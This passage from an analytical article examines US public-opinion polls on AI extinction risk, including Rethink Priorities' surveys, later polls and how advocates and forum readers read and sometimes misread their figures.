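In its 2025 report, Rethink Priorities said the comparisons with 2023 meant that 57–59% of adults would be expected to report more worry than they would have two years earlier. That is a mistake, because the same probability of superiority can result from different numbers of people becoming more worried. In the invented example, it would be 0.875 if both people moved up one step, so that 100% worried more, or if one moved up two steps and the other stayed put, so that 50% did. The polls also sampled different people each time, so they can't show how many individuals changed.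 The formula, applied to the published percentages, implies that a random adult from 2025 would worry more than a random adult from April 2023 in about 45% of pairs, equally in about 28% and less in about 27%.

The largest drop in the share of people with little or no worry, from 68% to 60%, coincided with the team's change of survey platform. Surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, make it less likely that the change explains the whole drop. The observatory asked respondents recruited on Prolific to name three possible causes of human extinction. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The observatory calls its method rough, and with about 300 respondents, the step from 12% to 15% could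 easily be chance, but the overall rise is too large to be.

In the comments on *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024), Moss said the team had not directly examined why worry grew. He noted that people who agreed with the CAIS statement in 2023 had mentioned warnings from technology experts, films such as *The Terminator* and how fast AI seemed to be learning. Rethink Priorities had hoped to run Pulse every month, which might have let it link changes in worry to particular events, but a change in funding led it to plan quarterly waves instead.

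In 2025, Rethink Priorities thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, and planned to check this in a third wave later that year. It appears not to have published any results from a third wave by December 2026, which leaves *Wave 2 of Pulse* as the latest in the series.

Worry varied more between groups in 2025 than it had in April 2023. It was higher among women, Democrats and people with lower incomes. Rethink Priorities' summary also lists white adults among the more worried groups, but its main text lists non-white adults instead.

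### Danger, ethics and acceleration

Pulse also measured agreement with three views that often compete in public debate. The first was that advanced AI could seriously endanger humanity, so research, regulation or even a pause is needed. The second was that ethical problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations should take priority over more speculative harms. The third was that AI should be developed as fast as possible to gain its benefits. In 2024, Americans on average agreed with the first two and disagreed with the third.

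Rethink Priorities found that people who agreed more with the warning about danger also tended to agree more with the ethics statement, even though the ethics statement played down speculative harms. The rank correlation was 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1. People who agreed more with the acceleration statement tended to agree less with the danger statement (−0.34) and the ethics statement (−0.18). Some people's tendency to agree with any survey statement can't explain this pattern, because it would have pushed all three correlations upwards.

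In 2025, the team showed the statements to 2,818 respondents and gave half of them a version of the ethics statement that did not mention speculative harms. On a scale from −3 to +3, agreement averaged 1.4 for the new version, 1.0 for the old one, 1.2 for the danger statement and −0.3 for the acceleration statement. Agreement with the new version was also more closely correlated with agreement with the danger statement. Many people evidently cared about bias and privacy but did not want to rank them above catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities contrasted these respondents with advocates who focus on one kind of risk and sometimes disparage those who work on the other.

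The danger statement combined a warning with several possible remedies, so the average response does not show how many people wanted any particular remedy. Agreement is also weak evidence of how high a priority people gave AI risk. In 2024, Americans placed AI risk in the bottom half of ten causes by importance, well behind cancer research and mental health, although they rated almost every cause as fairly important. Democrats and Republicans gave AI risk similar ratings.

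### Concern and salience in 2026

In 2026, YouGov repeated its 2023 question about concern over AI ending humanity, and this time found a wide political gap. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged, at 44% compared with 45% in 2023. YouGov again asked whether people were "concerned", so liberals may have come to think extinction more likely, or they may have become more anxious about it.

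Other polls found more concern. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published in September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute had found 76% of voters at least somewhat concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race, so the Quinnipiac result does not establish a rise since then. The institute's question offered three degrees of concern and only one answer for people who had none, which may help explain why its figure was so far above the 46% that YouGov had found three months earlier. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

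Also in September 2026, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The same week, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, following warnings from people in the industry. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published that week too, gave a slightly lower figure. All three articles may describe the same poll rather than three separate findings.

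A few months earlier, far fewer people had said that extinction was likely. The online magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% thought so (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The warnings from the industry may have changed some minds by September, but the questions also differed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15%, the median answer in June 2023, could reasonably see a moderate risk without thinking extinction likely.

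The same poll asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did name AI. Most of the voters who named AI therefore did not think extinction likely, and may have chosen AI for other reasons.

Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger would remain theoretical for voters until they saw its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compared this with the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had guaranteed a right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022.

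## How advocates and policy audiences used the results

### The use the team had in mind

Elsey and Moss wrote that their April 2023 estimates could inform policymaking and advocacy on AI risk. They expected the public to be "broadly receptive" to well-designed regulation and to efforts to stop companies from racing one another. But they warned that more extreme stances might have "little mass appeal", partly because people expected substantial good from AI. Rethink Priorities added that it was describing current opinion, not what opinion ought to be, and that campaigning could change it.

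Elsey and Moss did not say which stances they considered extreme. They probably meant a ban, and presumably not a pause, which had 51% support. In Public First's March 2023 poll, which AI Impacts included in its list, 24% called a ban on new AI research a good idea and 48% a bad one.

Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), a press release of 28 September, summarised the three 2023 studies. The full headline also included Americans' belief that reducing AI risk was a global priority, but omitted their support for a pause, which was the first key finding listed. The release also included results less useful to campaigners, such as the low level of daily worry.

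The headline linked the two findings with the word "believing", as if people wanted regulation because they agreed with the CAIS statement. The data can't show that, because the 70% who wanted regulation came from the April sample and the 59% who agreed with the statement came from a different sample in June. If both figures hold for the whole population, anywhere from 29% (70 + 59 − 100) to 59% of adults held both views.

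The release also appears to misstate the share of disagreeing respondents who thought AI was not yet a threat. It gives 7.9%, but Moss and Sleegers found 21.6%. The 7.9% were those who made this argument and also said that other priorities mattered more. The release therefore counted about 27 people instead of 74, which made one of the three most common objections look marginal. The mix-up probably started with the summary of the original study, which gives no percentage for the "not yet" theme and mentions "not yet" right beside the 7.9% in its overview of the themes.

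### How forum readers interpreted the numbers

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the April report compared the public's choices for the most likely cause of extinction with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. The reader used an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord for asteroids.

| Danger | Public: share choosing it as the likeliest cause of extinction | Forecasts: chance that it would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred |
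|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42% | 31% |
| Climate change | 27% | 7% |
| Asteroid impact | 9% | About 0% |
| Pandemic | 8% | 14% natural, 28% engineered |
| AI | 4% | 46% |

The 42-point gap on AI is the difference between a percentage of people and a probability, which aren't directly comparable. If every American put the chance of extinction at 30% from nuclear war and 29% from AI, the poll would show 100% for nuclear war and 0% for AI. The forecasts also came from separate questions and add up to 126%, so they can't be shares of a single total.

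Rethink Priorities replied that comparing the raw percentages was incorrect, noting that its question was about extinction while the forecasts were about catastrophes more generally. It thought the rankings might still reveal a real difference, since AI ranked first in the forecasts and last among the public. Because Democrats and Republicans differed so much, the team suspected that some respondents had named the danger people on their side were expected to name, without thinking hard about which was most likely.

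Will Howard, who selected the follow-up study for the forum's curated posts, also misread one of its results. He was surprised that "only 23%" of people rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction. Moss corrected him in the comments on Moss and Sleegers' post, explaining that the figure was a share of those who disagreed with the CAIS statement. That 23% was about 80 people, or 7% of everyone recruited for the study.

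Moss added that the true share of doubters could be much larger. Some people who disagreed with the statement may have doubted extinction but given another reason, and some who agreed with it may have doubted extinction too. He referred Howard to the June poll, which had asked directly about the chance of extinction. Around 30% of respondents put it between 0 and 4%.

Howard also took the study as a sign that few people dismissed AI risk as science fiction, which would reassure campaigners who worry about that reaction. That conclusion has the same weakness, because the 2.9% who mentioned science fiction were a share only of those who disagreed, and they had to raise it unprompted.

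A third reader, David Nash, wrote that 55% of Americans considered AI an existential threat in early 2023, up from 44% in 2015. Moss replied that the 55% were people who told Monmouth they were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race. Monmouth's question, like YouGov's about concern, combined how worried people felt with what they expected to happen.

### The warning from AI Impacts

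AI Impacts noted beside both polls that Rethink Priorities "may have an agenda" and might decide whether to release a survey based on its results. The second point is more serious, because an organisation that publishes only the polls that suit its cause can mislead readers even if every published figure is accurate.

Outsiders can't rule out selective release of results by a team that works mostly on private commissions and held back three AI questions in June 2023. Elsey and Moss' report describes Rethink Priorities as independent, non-partisan and not funded by any candidate or party committee. That rules out an electoral interest, but the organization could still be committed to a cause. The published results are better evidence against selective release. A group trying to make the strongest case for a pause would have had good reason to omit the findings that only 4% saw AI as the most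 likely cause of extinction and that more people expected good from AI than harm.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) extended the warning about agendas to Public First and to Data for Progress, which had also polled on AI. It also questioned the June poll's median estimate of a 15% chance of extinction. It argued that people's true estimates "must be much lower" because they considered several other risks bigger.

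The arithmetic gives this argument some support. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, and thinks each of the four other dangers in the April poll is at least as likely to be the cause, must put the total chance at 75% or more to be consistent. Probably few people believe that. But the argument assumes that people's answers are consistent with each other. Many people may have no settled estimate, and so no true estimate that is lower than the one they gave. AI Impacts allowed for this by referring to true attitudes "insofar as they exist".

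### What majority support for a pause proves

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group Pause AI US, argued in 2023 that people worried about AI risk had relied too much on technical research and quiet influence, and should campaign publicly for a pause. She thought public pressure would help politicians resist industry lobbyists and make companies more willing to accept outside scrutiny. She also thought that even a campaign that failed to win a pause could make other safety measures look moderate.

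Elmore relied mainly on other organisations' polls. She cited YouGov's finding of 58–61% support for a pause, a late August 2023 poll with 58%, and the AI Policy Institute's results on extinction and slower development. She mentioned Rethink Priorities' 51% only in brackets, as a replication of YouGov's poll. Her proposal also went further than the polls. She wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development until it was safe to continue, which someone who supports a six-month pause might not want.

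One commenter suggested that if the public already agreed, campaigners should concentrate on policymakers. Another replied that people agreed only when a pollster asked them. Almost half of American adults also told pollsters they supported banning factory farming, which the second commenter took as a sign that vague agreement with an idea is different from active support for a specific policy. This commenter thought public support would matter only if AI influenced how people voted, and that it didn't.

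A member of Rethink Priorities' team replied that the gap between stated and real support should be smaller for AI, for two reasons. Most people eat meat, so a ban on factory farming would conflict with their interests in a way that a pause would not. Factory farming also has a bad reputation, so people may feel they ought to oppose it, whereas they face less social pressure about a pause. The team member cited the April test for social desirability bias and said it found no evidence of bias in either direction. That claim is a little stronger than the one in the April report, which said people might have slightly understated their belief in extinction.

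The point about self-interest was strong in 2023, when few people would have noticed a pause. It may weaken as people come to depend on AI. Elmore gave this as a reason to start campaigning early, because people who enjoyed using AI would be less willing to pause it later. People can also easily support a policy without much thought when it seems to require no sacrifice, so the absence of a conflict with self-interest doesn't show that their support is strong.

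Another commenter doubted that public opinion should decide whether to pause AI. The commenter cited a survey of 20 countries in which people who considered genetically modified food unsafe outnumbered those who considered it safe in almost all of them, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe, and concluded that experts' assessments should count for far more than polls. This objection applies to using polls as evidence that a pause is wise, but Elmore cited them mainly as evidence that a pause is politically feasible, which the objection doesn't address.

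### The slaughterhouse experiment

Rethink Priorities had its own evidence that a simple poll question can exaggerate support. In earlier surveys by the Sentience Institute and by two other researchers, about 39–43% of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses, although very few were vegetarian. In July 2022, Rethink Priorities asked 700 Americans on Prolific about such a ban. It told them what slaughterhouses were and gave them animal welfare arguments for and against the ban. It also asked half of them to explain their answer.

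Support for the ban was 20.4% among those who did not have to explain their answer and 7.9% among those who did. With only 350 people in each group, these estimates were very uncertain, and their intervals overlapped (11.0% to 34.7% and 4.3% to 14.0%). In a second survey, Rethink Priorities asked all 2,698 respondents to explain their answers, and 15.7% supported the ban while 67.7% opposed it. The larger survey gives the better estimate, though it also included many other questions about animals, which may have made people more sympathetic.

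The experiment tested only the effect of asking for an explanation. The earlier surveys differed in their wording, samples and answer options, so the rest of the drop from around 40% could have several causes, probably including misunderstanding. In one of those surveys, 27% of the people who agreed with a ban then said they had not realised it would leave them without meat.

Other evidence complicates the lesson. A commenter from the Sentience Institute said that the institute had still found considerable support for ending animal farming when its question included arguments on both sides, and argued that no wording is objectively correct. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, backed a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city, though the group behind it did not object to slaughterhouses elsewhere.

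The April 2023 pause question included a short opposing view, so it passed part of this test. But respondents were not asked to explain their answer or told what might be lost by pausing. Nobody reported an experiment of that kind on a pause in 2023, and later polls have not provided one. In a survey of 1,509 adults in summer 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found 67% in favour and 16% opposed. But respondents were told that some experts had proposed the pause and were given no argument against it.

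The closest later test is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Most of its policy questions had people choose between options, each paired with the strongest objection to it, and several came in more than one version. Support for oversight persisted across the versions. That suggests support for caution in general can persist when people hear counterarguments, but oversight requires much less of companies than a pause does.

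### Whether to talk about extinction

Moss and Sleegers also drew tentative lessons for campaigners. They thought comparing AI with nuclear war might cause a backlash, and the word "extinction" might put off people who would accept a warning about severe harm. They also thought many people needed to hear why preparations had to begin before AI became dangerous. The researchers recommended testing these ideas in experiments.

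In the comments, one reader argued that the CAIS statement should have mentioned climate change, because leaving it out made the signatories seem indifferent to it. Another expected that including it would annoy people on both the left and the right. Moss replied that nobody knew whether mentioning it would help or hurt, and that an experiment could test this cheaply. When a third reader suggested that the public might be put off because most of the messengers were "nerdy white men", Moss answered that women had been more supportive of a pause than men. This is evidence against the idea, but women might have been even more supportive if the warnings had come from other people.

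In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction don't mobilise the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act. Online searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low after the open letter and the CAIS statement.

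Trippenbach and colleagues' results fit the April 2023 poll, in which daily worry was more closely linked to expecting AI to do harm in general than to expecting extinction. They don't contradict the 59% agreement with the CAIS statement, since people can agree with a warning and do nothing about it. But the researchers also suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. That is hard to reconcile with Americans' views in September 2026, when about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, after warnings from people in the industry.

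A technology founder makes a similar case in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, arguing that only an organised public can protect AI regulation from the industry's lobbying. According to Moss, however, AI safety did quite well in Rethink Priorities' studies of how to present effective altruism, while "longtermism" was distinctly unpopular. Messages about AI risk could still be more popular than longtermism but less persuasive than messages about jobs and children.

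### Citations in research and policy

The polls seem to have had little visible influence outside the effective altruism movement and groups that follow AI polling. Government papers, testimony and think-tank reports appear to cite them rarely, if at all. Private briefings would leave no public trace, so the polls may have been more useful to policy staff than the citations suggest.

Two academic papers from 2026 use other polls in place of Rethink Priorities'. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that countries could come to see halting superintelligence as in their own interest if they believed that losing control of AI would be harmful enough. As part of its evidence that this belief is spreading, it reports that about 60% of the public supported the six-month pause, which matches YouGov's 58–61% rather than Rethink Priorities' 51%. However, a single result from 2023 can't show that concern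 has grown.

The other paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), uses the exact wording of the CAIS statement in a survey at Harvard. It contrasts the roughly 40% of Harvard undergraduates who agreed with the statement in 2024 with the 70% of voters who agreed in the AI Policy Institute's national poll in July 2023. That gap of about 30 points would be about 19 with Rethink Priorities' poll, in which 59% agreed, and about 15 with a June 2023 YouGov poll, also in the AI Impacts list, in which 55% agreed.

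In a recent forum comment, Moss cited the 15% median and the strong support for a pause from the 2023 surveys, but noted that the results were three years old and said he would expect more concern now.
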